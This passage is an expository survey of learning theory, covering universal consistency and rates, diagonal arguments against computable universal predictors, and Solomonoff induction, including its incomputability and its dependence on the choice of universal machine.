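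The class of all rules that a computer program can carry out is nonuniformly learnable because programs can be listed, at least if we ignore whether a computer could carry out the learning. But the class of all functions on an infinite domain is not nonuniformly learnable. If it were, it would be a union of classes H₁, H₂, H₃, …, each of finite VC dimension. We could then choose disjoint finite sets of inputs, one for each class, with each set too large for its class to shatter. Each set would have a labelling that no rule in its class produces. A function that combines these labellings would be outside every class, which contradicts the assumption that the union contains all functions.

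### Consistency without a deadline

A learner is universally consistent if, for every distribution, its expected error approaches the lowest error any rule could achieve as the number of examples grows. The number of examples it needs to get close can depend on the distribution. The lowest achievable error may be above zero. If each label has a 90% chance of being 1 whatever the input, even a predictor that knows this will be wrong at least 10% of the time.

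Charles Stone proved in 1977 that universally consistent learners exist. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes his result and later work extending it to far more general input spaces. One of Stone's examples is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new input by a majority vote among the k closest examples. In the biased-coin case, a rule that copies a single neighbour is wrong 18% of the time, because that is how often two flips of the coin differ. If k grows with the number of examples n, but more slowly than n (for example, as √n), the vote averages out the noise while the neighbours get closer to the new input. The error then falls towards 10%.

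This reliability holds over all distributions, and it is compatible with the worst-case theorem because that theorem lets the target change with the sample size, while consistency fixes the problem first and then lets the data grow. But consistency is a very weak standard. On the whole numbers, a learner that memorises every label and answers 0 for all other inputs also achieves zero error in the limit on every noise-free target, because the chance that a new input is unseen shrinks to zero as the data grow. With forty yes-or-no features, a million examples leave almost every input unseen, and on those unseen inputs this learner does no better than its fixed guess.

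Universal consistency also doesn't guarantee any rate of convergence. Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi show in a 1996 book that for any learner and any sequence R(n) that approaches zero, however slowly, there is a noise-free problem on which the learner's expected error is at least R(n) for infinitely many n.

For example, suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and those beyond k have a total probability of about 1/log k. After n examples, the unseen inputs have a total probability of roughly 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a million to a trillion. If a coin flip chose each input's label, no learner can do better than chance on the unseen inputs. Distributions with heavier tails make learning even slower. So although a universally consistent learner's error eventually approaches the minimum, the theorem gives no way to calculate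 whether a billion examples will be enough to get close.

### Three learning rates

For smaller classes of functions, one can promise a speed without returning to the PAC definition. Bousquet and colleagues consider problems without noise, and say that a class is learnable at rate R if some learner satisfies

expected error after n examples ≤ C · R(cn)

for every distribution that the class can fit. The constants C and c can depend on the distribution. PAC learning, by contrast, sets one limit for all distributions at every sample size.

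Apart from trivial classes with fewer than three rules, every class has an exponential best rate (e⁻ⁿ), has a linear best rate (1/n), or requires arbitrarily slow rates.

Rules with a single threshold t, which label x as 1 when x is at least t, illustrate the two faster rates. If the inputs are whole numbers, the learner makes no more mistakes once it has seen the nearest possible input on each side of the threshold, and the chance of having missed either one shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. On the real line there may be no nearest input, so the gap between the closest examples on either side can keep shrinking without ever closing, and the best rate is linear. Both classes have a VC dimension of 1, so their PAC bounds are the same.

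Bousquet and colleagues identify the rate with a game. In each round, an opponent names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong. The opponent's answers must all fit some rule in the class. If the learner can force every game to end after finitely many rounds, the class has an exponential rate. With whole-number thresholds, the learner can start by guessing 0. If that guess is wrong at input x, the threshold is at most x, which leaves only finitely many possibilities. With real-number thresholds, the opponent can continue forever by naming the midpoint of the remaining interval each time.

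In a harder version of the game, the opponent names one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and every combination of labels for those inputs must still be possible each time. If the opponent can survive this version, the class requires arbitrarily slow rates. If the opponent can survive only the easier version, the rate is linear.

A class can be learnable at an exponential rate even though it is not PAC learnable. Suppose the inputs are divided into blocks of size one, two, three and so on, and the class contains every rule that assigns the label 1 only to inputs within a single block. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a single example with the label 1 identifies the block, which leaves only finitely many rules. For any fixed distribution, the error therefore falls exponentially with the sample size. No single sample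 size is enough for all distributions, because the block can be arbitrarily large.

Empirical risk minimisation is less dependable here than in the PAC theory, because a learner that uses it can be arbitrarily slow even on some classes with an exponential rate. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) gives the method's possible rates when labels can be noisy, measuring error as the excess over the best in the class. The rates are exponential for finite classes, faster than 1/√n for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow for all others. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the question to the best possible learner, with definitions that also cover rates that come arbitrarily close to a limit without reaching it.

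The table shows what each standard covers. Its last column is about the class of all yes-or-no functions on an infinite domain such as the real line.

| Standard | Must hold for | Number of examples can depend on | All functions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC learning | every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs | ε and δ | No |
| Agnostic PAC learning | every distribution, against the best rule in the class | ε and δ | No |
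| Nonuniform learning | every distribution, against each rule in the class | ε, δ and the competing rule | No |
| Learning at a universal rate | every distribution that the class can fit | ε and the distribution, with the form of the curve fixed | Not at any fixed rate |
| Universal consistency | every distribution, against the best of all rules | ε and the distribution | Yes |

### When the data are not independent

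All five standards assume that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution, which isn't true of many kinds of data, such as daily weather records. Without some assumption of this sort, even consistency can be impossible. Suppose that the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that a learner predicts each label before seeing it. No input repeats, so for any learner there is a target that makes every prediction wrong.

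*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) proposes assuming only that the input process is learnable, an assumption no learner could do without. A process is learnable if some learner is universally consistent under it, which here means that the learner's average error approaches zero for every target function. A learner is optimistically universal if it is universally consistent under every learnable process. The paper constructs such a learner for certain ways of presenting the data.

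When the inputs are whole numbers and the learner predicts labels one at a time, memorising already succeeds for every target under every process where any learner can do so. The memorising learner makes at most one mistake on each distinct input, so it succeeds whenever the share of new inputs in the sequence goes to zero. If that share does not go to zero, labels chosen by coin flips will make any learner wrong on about half of the new inputs, so no learner can succeed for every target.

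Memorising is not enough on the real line, because inputs from a continuous distribution almost never repeat. According to *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2022), earlier work by Blanchard and others showed that a simple variant of the nearest-neighbour rule is optimistically universal when the loss is bounded. The learnable processes in that setting go well beyond stationary ones, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) studies the same question for restricted classes of targets, which may be learnable under processes that are too difficult for the class of all functions.

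If an optimistically universal learner fails on some target under a given process, every other learner also fails on some target under that process, though perhaps a different one. The universal learner is therefore optimal among learners meant to handle every target. This optimality does not bound its regret, because another learner with the right answer built in can succeed on a target where the universal learner fails. Even where both succeed, the learner with the built-in answer may make far fewer mistakes.

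## The diagonal argument against a computable universal learner

For every learner that predicts sequences, some sequence makes every prediction wrong, but that sequence may have no finite description. Prediction looks easier if the sequence must be computable, meaning that some program can generate it, because programs can be listed.

A learner with unlimited computing power can learn to predict any computable sequence. It goes through the computable sequences in order, finds the first that agrees with the data so far, and predicts that sequence's next term. Only finitely many sequences come before the true one, and each mistake permanently rules out one of them, so after finitely many mistakes every prediction is right. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot starts from this strategy and asks how much of it still works when the learner must itself be a program.

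### Identification in the limit

In *Limiting recursion* (1965), Gold called a problem solved "in the limit" if an algorithm produces an endless series of guesses that, from some point on, are all the same and correct. In 1967 he made this a model of learning. In the version for functions, the learner receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and names a program after each one. It identifies f if it eventually settles on a program that computes f on every input.

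The learner does not have to know when it has settled. Suppose the class contains every sequence that is zero from some point on. A learner can always guess that only zeros will follow the last non-zero value it has seen. This guess eventually becomes right and stops changing, but no amount of data can rule out another non-zero value.

Taking the first candidate that fits also works for any class that can be effectively listed, meaning that one program always halts and computes the xth value of the ith function for every i and x. If only the predictions matter, a faster method is to predict whatever most of the remaining candidates predict. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) credits this method to Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so with a million candidate sequences of 0s and 1s, the learner makes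 at most 19 mistakes. For an infinite list, the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the true sequence's position.

Effectively listed classes can be very large. Bārzdiņš and Freivalds proved that a class of functions is contained in one if and only if there is a computable time bound t such that every function in the class has a program that takes at most t(x) steps on all but finitely many inputs x. One learner can therefore identify every function that some program computes within 2ˣ steps.

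No computable list contains all the total computable functions. If f₀, f₁, f₂, … were such a list, the function g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1 would be total and computable, but it would differ from f₀ at 0, from f₁ at 1, and so on. This is called a diagonal argument because it changes the diagonal entries of a table whose rows are the functions.

A learner might still succeed without a list of the functions it must learn. Call a function self-describing if its first value is the number of a program that computes it. Zeugmann and Zilles show that no effective list contains all the self-describing functions, but a learner can identify any of them by reading the first value and repeating it forever.

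No computable learner can identify every computable sequence of 0s and 1s by eventually settling on a correct program for it. Suppose one could. Take any finite string s, and compare s followed by endless 0s with s followed by endless 1s. The two sequences need different programs, so on at least one of them the learner must abandon the guess it made after s. A program can find such a change by running the learner on s0, s1, s00, s11 and so on. It then adds the bits that produced the change to s and repeats the search. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and so never identifies it.

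Zeugmann and Zilles give a stronger result. One learner can identify every function that is eventually zero, and another can identify every self-describing function, but no single learner can identify every function in both classes.

### Putnam against Carnap

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a similar argument about prediction in 1963. He was arguing against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly the evidence supports a prediction. Putnam treated this as a design for a "universal learning machine". Carnap was more cautious. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) quotes a passage in which he denied that a machine could invent scientific theories, but thought that one could often calculate how well the evidence supports a given hypothesis.

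In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg describes two conditions Putnam set for such a machine. If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability the machine gives to the correct next observation must eventually rise above one half and stay there. The machine must also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow its method.

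In its modern form, the proof that no predictor meets both conditions takes a few lines:

1. Take any program that reads a finite string of bits and gives a probability for each possible next bit.
2. Run it on the empty string. The two probabilities sum to one, so at least one bit has a probability of at most one half. Write that bit down, choosing 0 if there is a tie.
3. Run the program on the string written so far, and again add a bit to which it gives at most one half.
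4. Repeat step 3 forever.

These instructions are themselves a program, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it never converges on the sequence. (Some programs can only approximate their probabilities, and then it may be impossible to tell whether a value is exactly one half. It is enough to approximate each probability to within 0.05 and pick a bit whose approximation is at most 0.55. The true probability of that bit is then at most 0.6.)

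The predictor also has high regret. It loses at least one bit at every step, while a competitor that generates the sequence loses nothing, so after a million steps the regret is at least a million bits. Therefore, no computable predictor can be universally reliable over the computable sequences or universally optimal among the computable predictors.

### A frequency counter and its successor

One predictor counts how often each bit has occurred. After n bits, k of them 1s, it assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1.

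| Bits so far | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 |

The defeating sequence is 010101…, which is about the simplest pattern after a constant one. Over the first 100 bits, the predictor's total log loss is 103 bits, slightly more than the 100 bits it would have incurred by assigning probability one half every time.

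The obvious repair is to keep separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. The new predictor soon learns to predict alternating bits, but the same construction defeats it with a sequence that starts with 001 and then repeats 0011 forever. A predictor that looks at the last two bits would learn that sequence and fail on another. Some computable predictor gets any given computable sequence right, but none gets them all right, because for each predictor the construction produces a computable sequence that defeats it.

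### What the defeating sequence costs

The program for the defeating sequence consists of the predictor's program and a short loop that runs it and outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. If the predictor is 10,000 bits long and the loop is 500, the sequence has a program of 10,500 bits. So a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to k bits must itself be almost k bits long, or longer, no matter how much time it has to run.

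The sequence also takes little computing time to generate. Its first n bits require n runs of the predictor, on strings shorter than n bits, and n comparisons. Any predictor fast enough to use is therefore fast enough to generate the sequence, so the argument also applies to learners with time limits.

### Lower standards

Like convergence, beating chance cannot be guaranteed. If a computable predictor must always name a definite next bit, a program can generate a sequence that makes every prediction wrong.

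If a predictor may sometimes run forever without answering, its error rate can fall to zero on every computable sequence. Belot describes such a predictor, due to Karlis Podnieks in 1975. After n bits, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one reproduces all n bits and outputs another, which it uses as its prediction. A program that causes a mistake never fits the data again, so the predictor makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million bits.

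The diagonal construction fails here because it has to wait for each prediction, so if the predictor stops answering, the sequence stops too. But allowing the predictor not to answer has little practical value. If the first program for the true sequence is number 100, the predictor may fail to answer until it has seen 2¹⁰⁰ bits, and an observer can't tell in general whether an answer will come. If the predictor gives a default answer after a deadline, it always answers, and the diagonal argument applies again. Podnieks proved that even without a deadline, no program makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence.

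Belot finds that learning by enumeration, in which a program works through an effective list of sequences from the simplest to the most complicated, cannot beat chance on every computable sequence, even if the program may decline to predict. Bayesian programs can match any computable predictor if a probability just over one half counts as a correct prediction. But a Bayesian program that learns every self-describing sequence cannot start by assigning probability one to its data being computable, even when its designer knows that they are.

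### Help from outside

Putnam thought that his argument did not apply to ordinary science. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each stage they can use the earliest proposal that fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists who follow this procedure will eventually adopt it and keep it.

A machine can carry out the procedure, but the hypotheses must come from outside. No program can list every computable hypothesis. In 1994, Kevin Kelly and colleagues asked why Carnap's methods should not also be given hypotheses from outside. Sterkenburg agrees, and points out that a Bayesian learner given its hypotheses this way has an equivalent guarantee. Putnam's argument therefore gives no special reason to reject Carnap's approach, since the argument applies to any fixed method of predicting from data.

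In computability theory, an oracle is an outside source of answers that no program could compute. Suppose a learner has an oracle for the halting problem, which reports whether any given program will stop. The learner can then go through the programs in order, skip any that would run forever on the positions seen so far or on the next one, and predict with the first remaining program that fits the data. Every program ahead of the one that generates the sequence is either eventually ruled out or keeps predicting correctly, so this learner succeeds on every computable sequence.

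But we can run the diagonal construction on this learner too. The resulting sequence is not computable in the ordinary sense, though any machine with the same oracle could generate it, and the learner is wrong about every bit. A learner with a stronger oracle could handle that sequence, but the construction would then produce a new one that it gets wrong. Sterkenburg notes that the proof repeats in this way at every level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. So an oracle can make a learner reliable for all ordinary programs, but not for all machines with the same oracle. Solomonoff induction is an attempt to avoid this problem by weakening what it means for a predictor to be computable.

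### Nature is not an adversary

A natural objection is that the weather is not generated by running our prediction software and doing the opposite. Carnap raised a related objection to Putnam's example, a law under which the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that he would consider only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of the outcomes just before it. Putnam insisted that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, so an adequate account of those methods had to allow for it.

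The theorem does not estimate how often a predictor will fail in practice, so the objection is correct on that point. But a defeating sequence can arise without an adversary. The alternation of day and night, for example, defeats the frequency counter. Adversaries can also produce such sequences. In a guessing game, an opponent with a copy of the predictor can run it before each move and do the opposite.

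Even if nature never produces the sequences that defeat a given learner, the learner still needs an assumption about which sequences nature produces, though the assumption can be quite weak. By the theorem of Bārzdiņš and Freivalds, one computable learner can learn every sequence nature produces if a single computable time bound holds for all of them. But the time to compute a sequence that defeats this learner must exceed the bound infinitely often, and generating such a sequence takes little more time than running the learner. So the learner's total running time must infinitely often exceed the time needed to compute a single term of the sequences it learns.

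The sequences that occur in nature may not all be computable either. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

Belot shows that the sequences on which a predictor succeeds form a small class, in a sense defined by a game, without probabilities. Two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a finite string of bits. The second player wants the predictor to do no better than chance in the long run. If the predictor always answers, the second player can win by following a program, whatever the first player does. On each turn, the program adds the opposite of each predicted bit until the predictor's success rate is below one third. No finite run of successes therefore guarantees that a predictor will continue to beat chance. But a class that is small in this sense could still contain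 every sequence anyone will ever observe.

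## Solomonoff induction

The diagonal argument works against every predictor whose forecasts a program can compute. It does not work against Solomonoff's predictor, because a program can only approach that predictor's forecasts, never finish computing them. Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture, like the pair of forecasters in the nineteen-number example, but it covers every program.

### Mixing hypotheses

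Suppose the data are a sequence of 0s and 1s. A hypothesis is a rule μ that gives each finite string x a probability μ(x), the probability that the data begin with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), because one of the two bits must follow x. Mathematicians call such a rule a measure. Given measures μ₁, μ₂, … and positive weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to at most one, the mixture is

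ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

After observing the string x, Solomonoff induction assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to the next bit being 1. This is a weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after every bit.

For example, a mixture might give "every bit is 1" a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and give the remaining weight to a fair coin. Its first forecast of a 1 is 50.05%. After ten 1s in a row, the two hypotheses have almost equal weight and the forecast is 75%. After twenty, it is 99.95%.

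In this notation, the proof of the regret bound takes two lines. For any hypothesis μ with weight w, and any string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x)

log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/μ(x)) + log₂(1/w)

The first line holds because the other terms of the sum cannot be negative. The second follows from taking logarithms, which turns the probabilities of x into total log losses.

The mixture therefore loses at most 10 bits more than a hypothesis of weight 2⁻¹⁰, however long the sequence. If the data are all 1s, the mixture in the example loses 9 bits over the first ten rounds and less than one more bit over all the rest, while the fair-coin forecaster loses a million bits in a million rounds. If a 0 ever appears, "every bit is 1" is ruled out, and the mixture's total loss ends up 0.0014 bits higher than the fair-coin forecaster's.

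### Programs that stall

Each computable measure is computed by some program, so there are only countably many of them. A mixture over all of them therefore exists, and by the bound it predicts nearly as well as every computable predictor. Solomonoff described this mixture in 1964 and, as Sterkenburg notes, saw that it was not computable. The obstacle is again the halting problem, because no program can identify all the candidates that never give an answer for some strings.

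Around 1970, Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, solved this problem by leaving the faulty programs in. He used monotone machines, which read input bits one at a time and write output bits that they can never erase. If the input bits are fair coin flips, the probability that the machine's output begins with x defines a function ν(x).

Suppose a machine reads one bit. If the bit is 0, it prints 0s forever. If the bit is 1, it prints a single 1 and then computes forever without printing anything else. Then ν(0) and ν(1) are both one half, but ν(10) and ν(11) are both zero, so half of the probability has no continuation. A function like this is a semimeasure, which has to satisfy only

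ν(empty string) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

The shortfall in the second inequality is the probability that the output stops after x.

A program can list all the monotone machines, since it does not have to determine which of them stall. It can also approximate each ν(x) from below by running the corresponding machine on more and more inputs for more and more steps. Whenever an input of k bits produces output that begins with x, the program adds 2⁻ᵏ to its estimate, skipping inputs that extend one it has already counted. The estimates never decrease, and they converge to ν(x). Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called lower semicomputable, and monotone machines produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

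The universal mixture is the weighted sum over this list. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) points out that, with Levin's extension, the mixture is itself lower semicomputable and so belongs to the class it mixes. No mixture over the computable measures has this property.

Some researchers interpret the shortfall as the chance that the world ends after x. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device, and asks why anyone who wanted to allow for that possibility would not encode it in the data. Solomonoff removed the shortfall by rescaling the two forecasts at each step so that they sum to one. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so the regret bound still holds.

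### A universal machine fed random bits

The same predictor also comes from a single universal monotone machine U, with coin flips as its program. Let M(x) be the probability that U's output begins with x. Then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x, and that would no longer do so without their last bit. A program of 20 bits contributes about one part in a million, and one of 21 bits contributes half as much.

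Lang shows in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* why this is a mixture. U first reads a code that selects one machine from the list, then passes the remaining bits to that machine. Random bits begin with a given k-bit code with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so that code adds 2⁻ᵏ to the weight of the semimeasure of the machine it selects. The more usual weights, 2⁻ᴷ for a semimeasure with Kolmogorov complexity K, give the same M up to a constant factor.

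Wolpert's theorem also starts from a uniform distribution, but reaches the opposite result. Hutter explains that the no-free-lunch theorems use a uniform distribution over the data, while Solomonoff induction uses one over the programs that generate the data. Coin flips almost never produce a million 1s directly, but they have a reasonable chance of producing a short program that prints 1s forever. That chance depends on the choice of U, which is the main point of dispute over whether M is neutral.

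### What the bound gives

Under the regret bound, M's total log loss exceeds that of any machine on the list by at most the length of that machine's code. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) stresses that individual machines can still beat M on individual sequences. For example, a machine that prints only 0s has zero loss on a sequence of 0s, while M always has some loss.

The sequence that defeats a given computable predictor shows how strong the bound is. In the earlier example, the predictor was 10,000 bits long, and a 10,500-bit program generated the sequence that defeats it. On that sequence, the predictor loses at least one bit in every round, forever, while M loses at most about 10,500 bits in total, plus a small overhead for its coding of programs. Each round in which M gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to M's loss, so there are at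 most about 10,500 such rounds.

No other predictor could do much better across all sources. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* notes that, by a counting argument, errors in proportion to the complexity of the source are unavoidable for most sources. For example, there are 2ᵏ sequences that begin with any k bits and continue with 0s. Averaged over all of them, any predictor gets half of the first k bits wrong.

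The bound limits the total loss, but not when it occurs. After a run of n ones, M gives a 0 probability 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of n. So M gives a 0 more probability after 2²⁰ ones than after a typical number of ones of about the same size. Hutter concedes that this looks odd, but the probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so large ones must be rare.

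The bound on total loss can also be a poor guide to future loss. Suppose the data consist of one picture, with a complexity of a million bits, repeated forever. The bound allows a loss of a million bits. Hutter gives a second bound, for future errors, which depends on the length of the shortest program for the source, given the data so far. After the first picture, a very short program is enough, so the second bound is small.

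### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

The regret bound makes no assumption about the data. If the data do come from some computable measure μ, M's forecasts also approach the true probabilities. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates the theorem that he published in 1978. Let dₜ be the difference, in round t, between the probability that rescaled M gives to a 1 and the true probability μ gives to it. Then the expected value of

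d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …

is at most ½ ln(1/w), where w is the weight of μ. That is about 0.35 times the complexity of μ in bits.

The proof uses the regret bound, which implies that M's expected extra log loss on data from μ is at most ln(1/w) nats. This loss is the sum of the expected extra losses in each round, and a round in which the forecasts differ by d contributes at least 2d². The expected sum of the squared differences is therefore at most ln(1/w)/2.

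For a source of weight 2⁻¹⁰, the expected sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most about 3.5. A difference of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of rounds with such a difference is below 350, even if the data never end. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit on that expected number is about 35,000.

M can converge on the true probabilities and still mispredict some bits, since the source may be noisy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a result that compares M with a predictor that uses μ itself. If that predictor makes E errors on average, M makes at most about √E more, up to a constant factor that depends on the source. After a million flips of a coin that gives 1s 70% of the time, E is 300,000 and √E is about 550.

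Convergence holds with probability 1, so exceptions are possible. A sequence of coin flips is Martin-Löf random if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. Hutter and Muchnik found in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* that the forecasts can fail to converge even on some sequences that pass all these tests.

### Reliability and optimality

M is therefore universally reliable over the computable sources, by the convergence theorem, and universally optimal relative to the semimeasures in the mixture, by the regret bound.

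The first guarantee does not apply to a coin whose bias is an incomputable number near 0.7, but the second does, because the frequency counter is a computable competitor. If the counter's code is 200 bits long, M loses at most 200 bits more than the counter. After a million flips, the counter has lost on average about 9 bits more than a forecaster who knows the exact bias. More generally, Hutter shows that M predicts well in an incomputable environment whenever some computable predictor does. If no competitor can predict a sequence better than chance, M may also do no better than chance.

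Sterkenburg points out that optimality in total loss also does not guarantee that the mixture's forecasts converge on the actual bits whenever some competitor's do. If the competitor converges slowly, its small losses can add up without limit. The mixture can then be badly wrong in an occasional round, forever, and make up for it by being slightly better in many others, so that it never falls behind by more than the permitted number of bits.

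### Approximations without a signal

Leike and Hutter show that M is not computable. If it were, the diagonal construction would give a computable sequence on which M loses at least one bit in every round, which would contradict the regret bound.

M(x) is still lower semicomputable, but a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, M(x1)/M(x). As more programs are found, the estimates of both numbers can only grow, while their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 0.01 to M(x0) and 0.01 to M(x1), which gives a forecast of 50% for a 1. If a new program adds 0.02 to M(x0), the forecast falls to 25%. If another then adds 0.04 to M(x1), the forecast rises to 62.5%.

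The forecasts are therefore only limit-computable, which means that some program produces an endless series of estimates that converge on the right value, but one can't tell how close the current estimate is. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer, which will be nearly right if the algorithm has run for long enough.

Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, removing the programs that stall leaves a mixture that is not even limit-computable, because computing it would require knowing which programs print forever.

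### Sterkenburg's verdict

Levin's extension seemed to escape the diagonal argument, because the class of semicomputable semimeasures contains a member that dominates all the others. Sterkenburg objects that this dominance concerns the probabilities of whole strings, while a prediction method has to forecast the next bit. Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof.

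Suppose a program could approximate M's forecasts from below, with estimates that never fall. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s and running the program's estimates for the bit after each one, working on all the positions in parallel. Because M converges on the sequence of all 1s, the estimate for a further 1 must eventually exceed one half at some position. We write a 0 at that position instead, then continue with 1s and repeat the process indefinitely.

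Every step of this construction finishes, so the sequence is computable. But at infinitely many positions M gives a 1 probability greater than one half and the bit is 0, which contradicts M's convergence on every computable sequence. The proof needs estimates that never fall, because otherwise an estimate above one half would not show that the true value is also above one half.

The class of limit-computable predictors has no universal member either, as the original diagonal argument shows when run with an oracle for the halting problem. Counting all these predictors as possible methods therefore does not answer the objection. If one instead drops the demand for computability and keeps only reliability, Sterkenburg argues that the plain mixture over computable measures would be the better choice, since it is just as reliable and gives proper probabilities.

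Sterkenburg also argues that being able to approximate M's forecasts with a program does not help. Anyone who uses M has to decide in each round when to stop and accept the current estimate. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which is not universal, by the diagonal argument. If no program can make it, M is still unattainable. He concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method". This follows from the proofs if a method is something that people or machines can carry out. The theorems about M as a mathematical object remain true.

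### An ideal standard

M's advocates mostly accept that nobody can run it. In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability, his name for M, "can serve as a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems". Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess. Searching every possible continuation would find the best move. No computer will ever complete that search, but programs that search a small part of the tree beat world champions. They also mention quantum electrodynamics, which in principle predicts almost all chemical processes but is too hard to apply to most of them, so chemists use approximations. They argue that in practice an incomputable ideal differs little from one that is infeasible to compute.

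Solomonoff wrote in a 2009 abstract, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that the method's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". His 2003 paper describes the practical task as finding, in the time available, a set of hypotheses that fit the data and have as much total weight as possible. A mixture over such a set keeps part of the guarantee, because the regret bound still holds against every hypothesis in the set.

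Sterkenburg argues that the advice to approximate M gives little guidance. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that, within some limit on running time, emulates only that predictor. Every computable predictor therefore counts as an approximation of some version of M, so the advice rules none of them out. It also gives no way to tell which of two approximations is better in the short run, and every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made M an ideal. He concludes that the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. The dependence on the universal machine also weakens the comparison with chess, because the rules of chess determine which moves are best, whereas each universal machine defines a different M.

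Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show how much of the guarantee still holds for an approximation. Suppose a predictor's expected total log loss is at most η bits above the ideal mixture's on data drawn from that mixture. Then its extra squared error, averaged over sources by prior weight, is at most a constant times η. For a single source of weight w, however, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η/w. If η is 0.01 bits, η/w is about 10 for a source of weight 2⁻¹⁰, but more than 10 million for one of weight 2⁻³⁰.

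The proof that the error can be this large uses a string that is very unlikely under the mixture but certain under one source. The approximation copies the mixture except after this string, where it guesses at random for a long time. If the string has probability 2⁻³⁰ under the mixture, ten million random guesses add less than 0.01 bits to the average loss. But if that one source generates the data, the approximation makes all ten million guesses.

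If a predictor stayed within a finite η of the ideal forever, its total error would be finite for every computable source. It would then be universally reliable, and the diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor can be. A computable predictor can therefore stay within a fixed η of the ideal only for a limited number of rounds.

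## Simplicity and the choice of language

Every version of Solomonoff's predictor M starts from a particular universal machine, which is in effect a programming language. A rule with a short program in one language may need a long program in another, so two people who use the predictor with different languages can make opposite forecasts from the same data. The invariance theorem limits the difference in program length to a constant, but that constant can be too large for the available data to offset.

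In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2023) considers a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary language such as Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so Solomonoff prediction gives 0 a higher probability as the next bit. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. The name comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which an emerald is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one. "Green" looks simpler to us, but in a language that treats "grue" as a basic word, "green" may need the longer definition.

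### A 1,000-bit translation cost

Suppose that on an ordinary machine U, the rule "0 forever" has a 20-bit program and the rule "100 zeros, then 1s forever" has a 40-bit program. After 100 zeros, both rules fit the data. M on U gives another 0 about a million times the probability of a 1, because the first program is 20 bits shorter.

Another machine, V, begins by reading 1,000 bits of its program. If they are all 0, V passes the rest of the program to U and prints whatever U prints. Otherwise it prints 100 zeros and then 1s forever. V is universal because it can run any program for U with 1,000 zeros added to the front. But a program made of coin flips almost never starts with 1,000 zeros, so M on V puts nearly all its weight on the sequence of 100 zeros followed by 1s. After 100 zeros, it gives another 0 a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

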